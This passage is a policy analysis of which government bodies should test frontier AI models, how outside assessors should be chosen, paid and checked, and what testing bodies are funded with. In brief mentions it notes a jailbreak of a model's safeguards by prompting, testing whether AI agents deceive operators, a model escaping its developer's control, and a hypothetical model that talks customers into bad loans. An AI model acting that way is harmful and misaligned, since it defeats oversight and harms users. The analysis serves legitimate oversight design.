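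This is an emergency power, so developers would not need approval for an ordinary release. It would still give Commerce a much clearer basis for acting than the export rules it used against Anthropic in June. That episode suggests that a department with a mission to promote growth can still restrict a company. The conflict between these roles may do more harm in routine cases, when a finding is worrying but no one close to the president is paying attention.

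Putting a new office inside an old department doesn't guarantee a fast start either. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill as introduced, points out that the under secretary is created only by a single line in the definitions. The bill authorises no funding for the office and gives it no special hiring powers, yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. It also doesn't mention CAISI, whose staff could have helped. The sponsors could fix all this with a page of text, but if the bill passed unchanged, the government would have nobody to write the rules by the deadline.

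### A security agency

The NSA has the best access to secrets. Its staff already have clearances and know which attacks on computer networks work. Two bills would give it an early look at every frontier model.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and developers would have to show the NSA each covered model before release. The NSA would check whether the model posed serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. This comes close to approval power, although the developer could release the model if the government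 missed its deadline.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would divide the work between NIST and the NSA. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would create a risk board in NIST and require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The NSA would get deeper access than any tester is legally entitled to today.

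The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk, or "could be modified" to do so. This is a sensible definition of what makes a model dangerous, but a developer may not know whether its model meets it until somebody has tested the model thoroughly. The FRONTIER Act instead covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can count these itself, but the threshold could miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

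The NSA's mission conflicts with testing because the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. Testers might want the developer to weaken this ability while other NSA staff want to use it. Foreign customers may also distrust a developer that gives its weights to an intelligence agency. Outsiders would see very little of the test results.

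The NSA is also weak in biology and would have to borrow people who know how pathogens grow, so its advantage in access to secrets depends on the danger being tested for. It probably makes sense for the agency to write and run the secret hacking tests and for another body to run the rest.

### An existing broad regulator

New York has put its frontier AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurance companies. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, while the state's attorney general takes violators to court. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it.

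A financial regulator is a more suitable choice than it may seem. The department has experience examining companies that would rather keep their affairs private, it charges the industry for its supervision, and it has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks since 2017. But the office's job is mostly to review what developers disclose, and it has no special access to federal secrets. If a large bank or insurer in New York got into trouble, the department's leaders would have little time for AI, much as Britain's merged financial regulator neglected the soundness of banks.

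Congress can also take away a state office's powers. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists New York's law among those the act is meant to restrict. In November, Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Some EU countries also preferred an existing regulator. Germany's government chose its Federal Network Agency, which oversees telecoms, energy and railways, as the main authority for the AI Act. Under the Act, it mainly supervises uses of AI, as Spain's agency does, so neither country's experience will help much in deciding who should test frontier models.

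In Britain, existing regulators have handled most questions about AI in their own sectors. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. There is a good argument for a single regulator when an AI system harms someone and each existing regulator thinks another is responsible. But that argument is about how companies use AI, and it doesn't justify making UK AISI part of the new regulator. A body that also handled complaints about discrimination and surveillance might neglect the search for dangerous abilities, as the multitask theory predicts.

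### A small tester that serves many regulators

A government can leave enforcement to existing regulators and have them share one specialist tester. The tester needs its own biologists and hackers but no power to fine anyone. UK AISI, which already helps British regulators, comes close to this.

The arrangement depends on the tester being allowed to pass on what it finds. Both the Great American AI Act draft and the AI Security and Innovation Act would restrict this by barring any government in the United States from regulating an activity using information that a developer gave the centre about it. The clause presumably encourages developers to share more. But the developer also supplies the model, so its lawyers could argue that the test results come from its information. A health regulator might then learn that a model gives dangerous medical advice and be unable to act on it.

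A better clause would protect trade secrets and specify which findings the tester must send to which regulator. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision for the outside auditors it would license. An auditor that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

A shared tester also has to decide whose work comes first. If the bank regulator and the health regulator both want tests before the same launch, each will think its own tests are more urgent. The host department could settle this by reserving part of the tester's time for testing models' most dangerous abilities and letting regulators pay for the rest.

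| Home | Time to start | Access to secrets | Legal powers | Conflicts of mission | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New standalone agency | Months to years | Has to be built | Whatever the law grants | Few at first | Its own head or board |
| Unit in a standards or science department | Short if a unit exists | Partial, with help from other agencies | Usually none | Promoting growth and technology | The department's minister |
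| Security agency | Short for cyber tests, longer for biology | Best | Would need a new law | May want to use the abilities it finds | Defence and intelligence leaders |
| Existing broad regulator | About a year in New York | Usually poor | Often strong in its own field | Older duties compete for attention | The regulator's head |
| Small tester serving many regulators | Short if it grows from an existing tester | Depends on its partners | Relies on the regulators | Few, but regulators compete for its time | Host department, with agreements with the regulators |

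For dangerous-capability tests, the last option looks best in a country that already has a good tester. The tester keeps a narrow mandate and doesn't have to build an enforcement agency. But this only works if some regulator has the power to act, and by late 2026 neither Britain nor the United States had clearly settled whether one did for frontier models. Without such a regulator, the tester would be in much the same position as CAISI.

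### Why the bills disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how Congress divides its work. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and its bill keeps the centre in NIST. Warner, who would send model weights to the NSA, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

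Lawmakers may favor the agencies they oversee because they know them and honestly trust them more. But a committee's support for an agency is weak evidence that the agency is the best host. Two different proposals also share the name SAFE AI Act. Warner proposed the first, under which NIST would lead the testing, and three House members released an outline of the second four months later, in November.

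Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September, citing Reuters, that the senators were still discussing the size of this power, disagreed about who would run the tests, and had published no text. Deciding the government's power separately from who runs the tests is risky, because a court reviewing a blocked release would want to know who tested the model and how. A secret test by the NSA would be much harder to defend in court than a published one by NIST.

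Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, from October, NIST would set the standards, and the government and outside groups would both test models continuously. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide suggested dividing the tests by expertise. Testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while an outside group might be good at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework leaves enforcement for later negotiations and leaves open who would combine the results when more than one organisation tests the same model.

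### When a second agency helps

Gersen (2006), in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, notes that a law can give a subject to one agency or several, and can cover the whole subject or leave part of it to nobody. He argues that lawmakers may create overlaps on purpose, since agencies that compete for a subject have a reason to become good at it. The same law can contain both overlaps and gaps. Executive Order 14409, for example, involves several agencies in testing models for hacking but none in testing them for biology.

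Agencies can also overlap by holding the same power on different terms. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials. But under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could challenge the department's authority in court.

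Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a politician who decides how many agencies should do a job. The agencies have their own goals and choose how much effort to make. A second agency helps most when the agencies' goals differ from the politician's. If even one agency's goals are close to the politician's, a second agency helps less, and two can do worse than one because each leaves the work to the other. The politician may not need a second agency if she can take the job away from the first.

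A much simpler game than Ting's shows how two agencies could do worse than one. Suppose a thorough search finds a dangerous ability 80 percent of the time. Each agency values finding the danger at 1, no matter who finds it, and an agency that searches loses 0.6 in effort. One agency on its own will search, because its expected gain of 0.8 is more than the 0.6 it loses.

If a second agency knows that the first is searching, it will not search, because it would add only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If neither knows what the other is doing, each searches just often enough to make the other indifferent between searching and not searching. This happens when each has a 75 percent chance of missing the danger, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Each therefore searches about 31 percent of the time, and both miss the danger 56 percent of the time.

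| Arrangement | Chance of finding the danger |
| --- | --- |
| One agency | 80% |
| Two agencies, and one relies on the other | 80% |
| Two agencies, and neither knows whether the other is searching | 44% |
| Two agencies, each rewarded for what its own search finds | 96% |

The last figure depends on each agency getting its full reward even if the other finds the same danger, and on their misses being unrelated. Two teams with the same prompts and scaffolding would tend to miss the same things, which would bring the figure back towards 80 percent.

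This suggests that a second tester is worth having if the first sits in a department that wants models released quickly, as Commerce may. The two teams should use different methods, and each should record its own search before seeing the other's results. If the first tester already wants to find dangers and has good managers, a government might do better to spend the money on giving that tester more time.

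### Tools for sharing the work

Governments rarely manage to give a subject to just one agency, so agencies need ways to share the work. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe four groups of tools. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements about who does what, or make rules together, and the president can coordinate them. In 2010, for example, the US environmental and road safety agencies issued joint rules for cars so that manufacturers would not face separate standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy.

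The AI bills rely mainly on consultation. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI's director would have to consult the president's science adviser, three cabinet secretaries and members of the intelligence community about evaluation methods, and again when conducting evaluations. They would have no deadline to reply. This may be harmless if the director sends a short email and carries on, but it could also let any of them delay a test by asking for another meeting. Consultation is most useful when the law requires the other agency to answer in writing and lets the work continue if it doesn't.

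Written agreements between agencies suit the more predictable parts of testing. CAISI and the NSA could agree which team writes the hacking tests, which staff can see the questions, and how soon each must tell the other about a jailbreak. Agencies can change such agreements quickly, which helps when models improve every few months. But courts will rarely enforce them, and an agency head who dislikes one can usually ignore it. So the law should settle the few points that matter most in a dispute, above all who makes the final decision.

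Joint rulemaking is probably too slow for setting test methods. It would make more sense for definitions, because a developer shouldn't have to work out whether its model counts as a frontier model under one agency's rule but not another's.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump chose to put a coordinator above the agencies. On 4 October 2026 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. A coordinator close to the president can settle disputes between cabinet departments faster than an agreement between agencies can. The White House might want one because several of the president's advisers disagreed in June over Anthropic's Fable 5.

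The Force will help only if it displaces some of those advisers' influence. If Clayton becomes one more person a developer has to persuade, he will make the process slower and no more predictable. In August, Warner and four other senators had already complained about the administration's "chaotic, opaque oversight" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

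Ting's model gives more reason for hope. If the head of the Force could take testing work away from an agency that did it badly, that threat might improve the tests without a second team. But Clayton would need technical staff from outside that agency to recognise a bad test. His other job as an intelligence chief also biases him, because he hears about foreign hackers every morning and has much less contact with people whom a chatbot has cheated. A future president could also dissolve or ignore the Force, so it is a poor place to keep test methods and records that a testing body will need for years.

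### A model with three risks at once

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The model can break into well-defended networks, it helps beginners with a dangerous virus more than any earlier model did, and it often talks customers into bad loans. In the United States, the NSA would know most about the first problem. CAISI could test the second with help from government biologists. The third would probably go to the Federal Trade Commission or financial regulators, most likely after customers had complained.

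Each agency could make a reasonable decision about its own problem and still leave the public worse off. For instance, the trusted partners who get a hacking model early under Executive Order 14409 often need a version with weaker filters, which in this case might also let through the advice about the virus. Somebody has to see both findings before the partners get the model. The developer could then offer a version that helps with network defence but still refuses questions about biology, and CAISI would need to check that it does.

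The three findings also need different treatment. Help with a virus could justify holding the model back, because nobody can undo an epidemic. The hacking ability might justify a few weeks of restricted access. Bad loan advice is serious, but it should not delay a release by itself, because a regulator can usually order refunds. If every agency could stop a launch over its own concern, the most cautious agency would cause most of the delays, and it might be worried about the least dangerous problem.

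The agencies can prepare for this before any such model exists. One lead tester should negotiate access with the developer and keep a single record of the findings, including which version of the model each team examined. The specialists should have fixed dates for their parts of the work, and one named official should decide based on the whole record. The consumer regulator would get its findings at the same time but act under its own law. If the specialists disagree about how two risks interact, the lead tester should run a joint test on the version the developer means to release, since separate tests of different versions would not settle the question.

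## Deciding which tests outside assessors may run

A lead tester can give some of its work to outside assessors rather than employ every specialist it needs. These are private or government-contracted organisations that test or audit models under public rules. Using them can keep the public body very small. Stein and colleagues estimate that about eight US officials are enough to oversee radio devices because private laboratories do the testing.

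When outside assessors run the tests, the public body learns less about the models. It also has to rely on people who may want to please the developer. The size of that risk depends mostly on who chooses the assessor, who pays it and who checks its work.

### Which tests a public body should keep

Stein and colleagues wanted to know why some of their nine auditing regimes rely on public testers and others on private ones. They scored each regime on several factors, four of which make up what they call "criticality".

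| Factor | How they measured it |
| --- | --- |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact of a related accident in Britain's National Risk Register |
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of the international technical standards, and the share still being written |
| Secrecy of the information | The strictest government classification that applies to it |
| Cost of verifying a firm's claims | How invasive the tests are, from checking the logic on paper to experiments in real use |

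They rated each factor low, medium or high and ranked the regimes. Public bodies do more of the testing where criticality is high and a few firms dominate the market, as with aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Where criticality is low, private auditors do most of the testing, partly because there are too many products for officials to test.

The measures are rough. A British list of national risks is an odd way to rate American accounting. Radio devices got the top score for secrecy because of export controls, yet private firms test them. For advanced AI, the average across all factors, on a scale from 1 to 3, ran from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be. That range includes both power-grid cybersecurity (1.86) and nuclear cybersecurity (2.66), so a government can't tell from the scores alone which of them AI resembles.

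The study did not measure how well the regimes worked, so it rests on the assumption that auditing is effective when the auditor suits the conditions. For example, perhaps governments test aircraft themselves because crashes frightened the public, and private laboratories might have done just as well.

With those limits, they divide AI tests as follows.

| Work | Who should do it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
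| Adversarial tests for critical dangers, with grey-box or white-box access | The public body, or experts it appoints | Sensitive results and few standard methods |
| Standard benchmarks using black-box access | Private assessors under public oversight | Cheap, repeatable and less sensitive |
| Audits of how a developer manages risk | Private assessors under public oversight | Other industries already have auditors who do this |
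| Audits of a developer's security | Mostly private assessors | Similar practice exists, but some audits expose secrets |

Depth of access is a reasonable starting point for deciding which tests assessors may run, but it is a poor guide to how sensitive a result will be. Amazon's researchers got round Claude Fable 5's safeguards just by prompting it. A testing body should therefore also consider what a test might reveal, and only let assessors search for jailbreaks if they can keep what they find secure.

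The division can change over time. In fields such as aviation and medicine, regulators with continued access to information learned enough to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. An AI testing body that handed over its hardest tests now would have less chance to learn how to standardise them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to hire an outside assessor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Those with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose its auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

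They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, about 20 percent of them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories under those rules then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction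 at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, this is much stronger evidence than comparing a regulator before and after a disaster. Some auditors also worked under both sets of rules and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. But the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so we don't know how much each change contributed.

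Under the old rules, a factory could press for a clean report without promising a bonus, because it could hire someone else the next year. A law that only forbids paying an assessor for a good result leaves that threat in place.

Cheating is harder to prove in AI tests than in smokestack readings. If an auditor falsifies a smokestack reading, a second reading can show it. An AI assessor can please a developer by stopping elicitation a week early and truthfully reporting that it found nothing. Assigning assessors at random and paying them centrally would remove the reason to please the developer, but a lazy assessor could still do too little work without being caught unless someone repeated the test properly.

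Gujarat also had many auditors and hundreds of factories. With five major developers and perhaps two assessors who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a random draw would soon send an assessor back to the same developer. Central payment and repeat tests would probably matter more than random assignment.

### Boeing employees who certified for the FAA

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, went further than hiring private auditors. Since 2009 it has authorised a unit inside Boeing, staffed by Boeing employees, to approve parts of Boeing's own aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the delegated work itself.

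Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Several official inquiries examined how the 737 MAX had won approval.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. FAA engineers did not fully understand the flight-control software MCAS, which Boeing had presented as a modification of an existing system. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it could also act at low speed. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

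A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had too few specialists involved and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents perceived such pressure. It also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and considered the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

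Some inquiries blamed delegation, but an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS, and a company can deceive officials even when they do all the testing themselves. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and limited what the agency could delegate before reviewing new safety-critical features.

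The case is strong evidence against letting a developer's employees do a public tester's job, but weaker evidence against using independent assessors, who don't have a manager at the developer. The FAA's trouble with MCAS would arise with either group, though, because an agency needs technical knowledge to decide what it can safely delegate. An AI developer could similarly describe a new tool or a relaxed filter as a minor update, and a public body that had stopped testing models might have nobody able to recognize that the change was more than minor.

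### Audits in Illinois and California

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor. The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the reports, while California and New York require no audit.

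The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the rules described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. These rules would prevent a crude bribe, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, which was the weakness in Gujarat.

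The audit also has a narrow purpose, which is to check whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the developer to have a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and uses third parties to check its work. An auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly even though the developer's tests were too easy. The audit is still useful because it lets a public tester spend its time testing models instead of checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

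Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. The bill wouldn't specify who needs an audit or who pays for it, but a public record of complaints would help a developer's customers, or a testing body, avoid a bad auditor.

SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and withdraw those designations. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some legal protection in injury lawsuits. This protection would give developers a good reason to take part, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. It would also weaken lawsuits, which are one of the few ways to find out after an accident that a certificate was worthless.

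### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

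The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could narrow its auditor's task or end the contract without breaking any law, so the auditor would have even less protection than one in Illinois. The overseer could partly make up for this by insisting on seeing each contract and the full report. Otherwise, outsiders would mostly have to trust the company's account of its own audit.

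### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has privately shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

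Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The government would have to show that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and that it could cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused harm on that scale, though the bill would let a judge act on the risk before any harm occurred.

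A judge would guard against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic also has an interest in having one, because in June the commerce secretary restricted its models by letter. Under this bill, he would presumably have had to show a court his evidence.

Despite the 72-hour deadline, an evaluator who found a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could, on the reported wording, wait until the end to tell Commerce. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license outside assessors, starts its 72-hour clock when the assessor determines that the risk is imminent. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

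Anthropic's June policy framework has better ideas than the draft bill for keeping evaluators independent. In it, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on such things as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. A waiting period could delay moves between evaluators and developers, and a common industry fund could replace direct payment by developers. The draft bill would allow direct payment, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* also reports.

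Shopping for a favourable evaluator can do a lot of damage even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each evaluator independently has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If a developer privately hires four and submits only the most favourable report, it will have to admit the danger only if all four find it, which has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). A simple remedy is to make developers register each assessment before it starts and submit every result.

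The bill would also override state rules on third-party audits. If it passed before 2028, Illinois might never get its first audit.

### What the FRONTIER Act adds

The FRONTIER Act would also let developers hire their assessors, but it would give the government more ways to check them. The largest developers would need a licensed assessor to review their safeguards and governance continually and report at least every six months. Under the bill text published by Trahan's office, the assessor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the conclusions before officials saw them. The government could order another assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

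An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give the assessor a strong reason to report problems. The Government Accountability Office would examine the assessors' independence from the industry every year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

But the bill would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But it leaves a careless assessor with little to fear except losing its licence, so that threat has to be serious.

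### Regulatory markets

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that private firms set requirements for AI developers as well as run tests. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than it is with existing tools. Several licensed firms would compete to turn that outcome into detailed requirements and tests, and each developer would have to hire one of them and meet its requirements. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

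A market of private regulators could pay for research that a public agency can't afford. Nobody yet knows how best to test a frontier model, and a firm that found a cheaper or more accurate method could win customers. A comparable private regulator already oversees American securities brokers under government supervision, but it has no competitors, and Hadfield considers competition essential.

Developers would prefer a lenient regulator. Hadfield answers that a lenient regulator would lose its licence, and with it all its customers, if it failed to deliver the outcome the government requires. She argues that the risk of capture is probably no higher than with a public agency and may be lower, since politicians depend on campaign money and officials often lack expertise. She accepts that the scheme works only if the government can oversee the private regulators.

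Judging firms by their results works best where failures are frequent. If one firm's self-driving cars crash twice as often as another's, officials can see the difference within months. But a firm that does a poor job of testing models for biological weapons risks could have a perfect record for years. To catch it, the government would have to test some of the same models itself, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

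The threat to withdraw a licence could also lack credibility in such a small industry. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms audited most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong case against one of them, KPMG, but settled, reportedly in part to avoid leaving only three. If only two firms could test frontier models for biological dangers, a government would be just as reluctant to close one.

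### Federal research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the secret hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409. These centres are private non-profit or university-run organisations that do long-term work for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They would assess the evaluation standards, but officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

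These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, acknowledges that another step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

This would solve the problem that Illinois leaves open, but it would create a conflict of interest. The Defense Department would appoint and pay the centres, which would be checking the benchmark of one of its own agencies, the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was bad. Congress could reduce the pressure by paying for this work separately and having the centre send its findings to the Commerce Department and the relevant committees as well as the NSA.

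### Choosing, paying and checking

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Independent engineers, by repeating readings |
| Boeing's certification unit before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | FAA |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Readers of the published report, at least |
| California's AB 1405 | Depends on other laws | Depends on other laws | State agency that enrols auditors and takes complaints |
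| California's SB 813 (2025 version) | Developer | Presumably the developer | State attorney general |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Possibly the promised overseer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Presumably the developer | Developer | Commerce Department, through registration |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | Commerce Department, which can order repeat assessments |
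| Regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government, through licences |
| Federal research centres | Defense Department | Defense Department | Officials who make the final decision |

Most of the AI schemes let the company choose and pay its own auditor, which is the part of the Gujarat system that failed. Changing this need not be expensive. The government could charge developers a fee, put it in a common fund and have the testing body assign the assessors. A developer could still object to an assessor with a conflict of interest, but it should have to give its reasons in writing.

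The testing body also has to repeat some of the assessors' work. Suppose an assessor can keep a $2 million contract by hiding a finding, but would lose a $20 million licence if caught. If a repeat test exposes the hidden finding half the time, the testing body has to repeat more than 20 percent of assessments for the expected loss from hiding to exceed the gain (0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million = $2 million). It has to repeat more if the licence is worth less or if repeat tests expose hidden findings less often.

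For now, a public body should run the deepest tests for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, either on its own or with experts it appoints and pays. Outside assessors can run standard benchmarks, audit developers' procedures and do most of the security checks. The public body should still do some of this work each year so its staff can recognise poor work. If it later gives outsiders some of the deeper tests, it should start with those that regularly give the same result when it repeats them.

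## Working out staff, skills and budget

A public body can keep the most in-depth tests in-house only if it employs people who can run them. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, but CAISI, the US body, has a fraction of UK AISI's budget. The EU's AI Office supervises the same companies with a few dozen safety staff.

### What the existing bodies have

CAISI has less funding than UK AISI, but reports differ on how much less. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News put it at about eight times. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from a loan.

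Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal computing projects. The think tank IFP therefore estimates that CAISI had about $15 million for the year. Transformer used that estimate, while ABC News counted only the $10 million from Congress. UK AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is 5.9 times the $15 million estimate and 8.8 times the $10 million figure. The $15 million estimate is a better guide to what CAISI could spend in 2026, while the $10 million figure better reflects what it could count on afterwards.

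Neither figure includes help from outside the budget. UK AISI says it has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and CAISI borrows experts from other agencies.

The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. In June, NIST officials gave the total as $28 million in Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would fund rapid testing. The other $5 million would fund research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

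The increase would pay for 34 new posts, 29 of them technical. Two are for specialists in offensive hacking. None has "biologist" in its title, although the request mentions chemical and biological threats, so CAISI would presumably keep borrowing biologists. NIST expects the money to double the number of testing reports it publishes in 2027, from four to eight. That target is odd because the administration told it in June to stop publishing such reports.

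UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff but doesn't say how many people it employs in total. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). techUK's *Budget Bytes*, published after the Budget, lists the same sum. The announcement doesn't specify how many years the money covers. If the money were spread evenly over three years and existing funding continued, UK AISI would have £106 million a year.

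The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has over 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (quoted in Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press reports in the summer of 2026 gave slightly lower figures for the safety unit: 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). The safety unit and a separate unit that handles compliance with the Act have 71 people in total and expect about 40 more posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

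| Body | Annual funding | Staff | Technical staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
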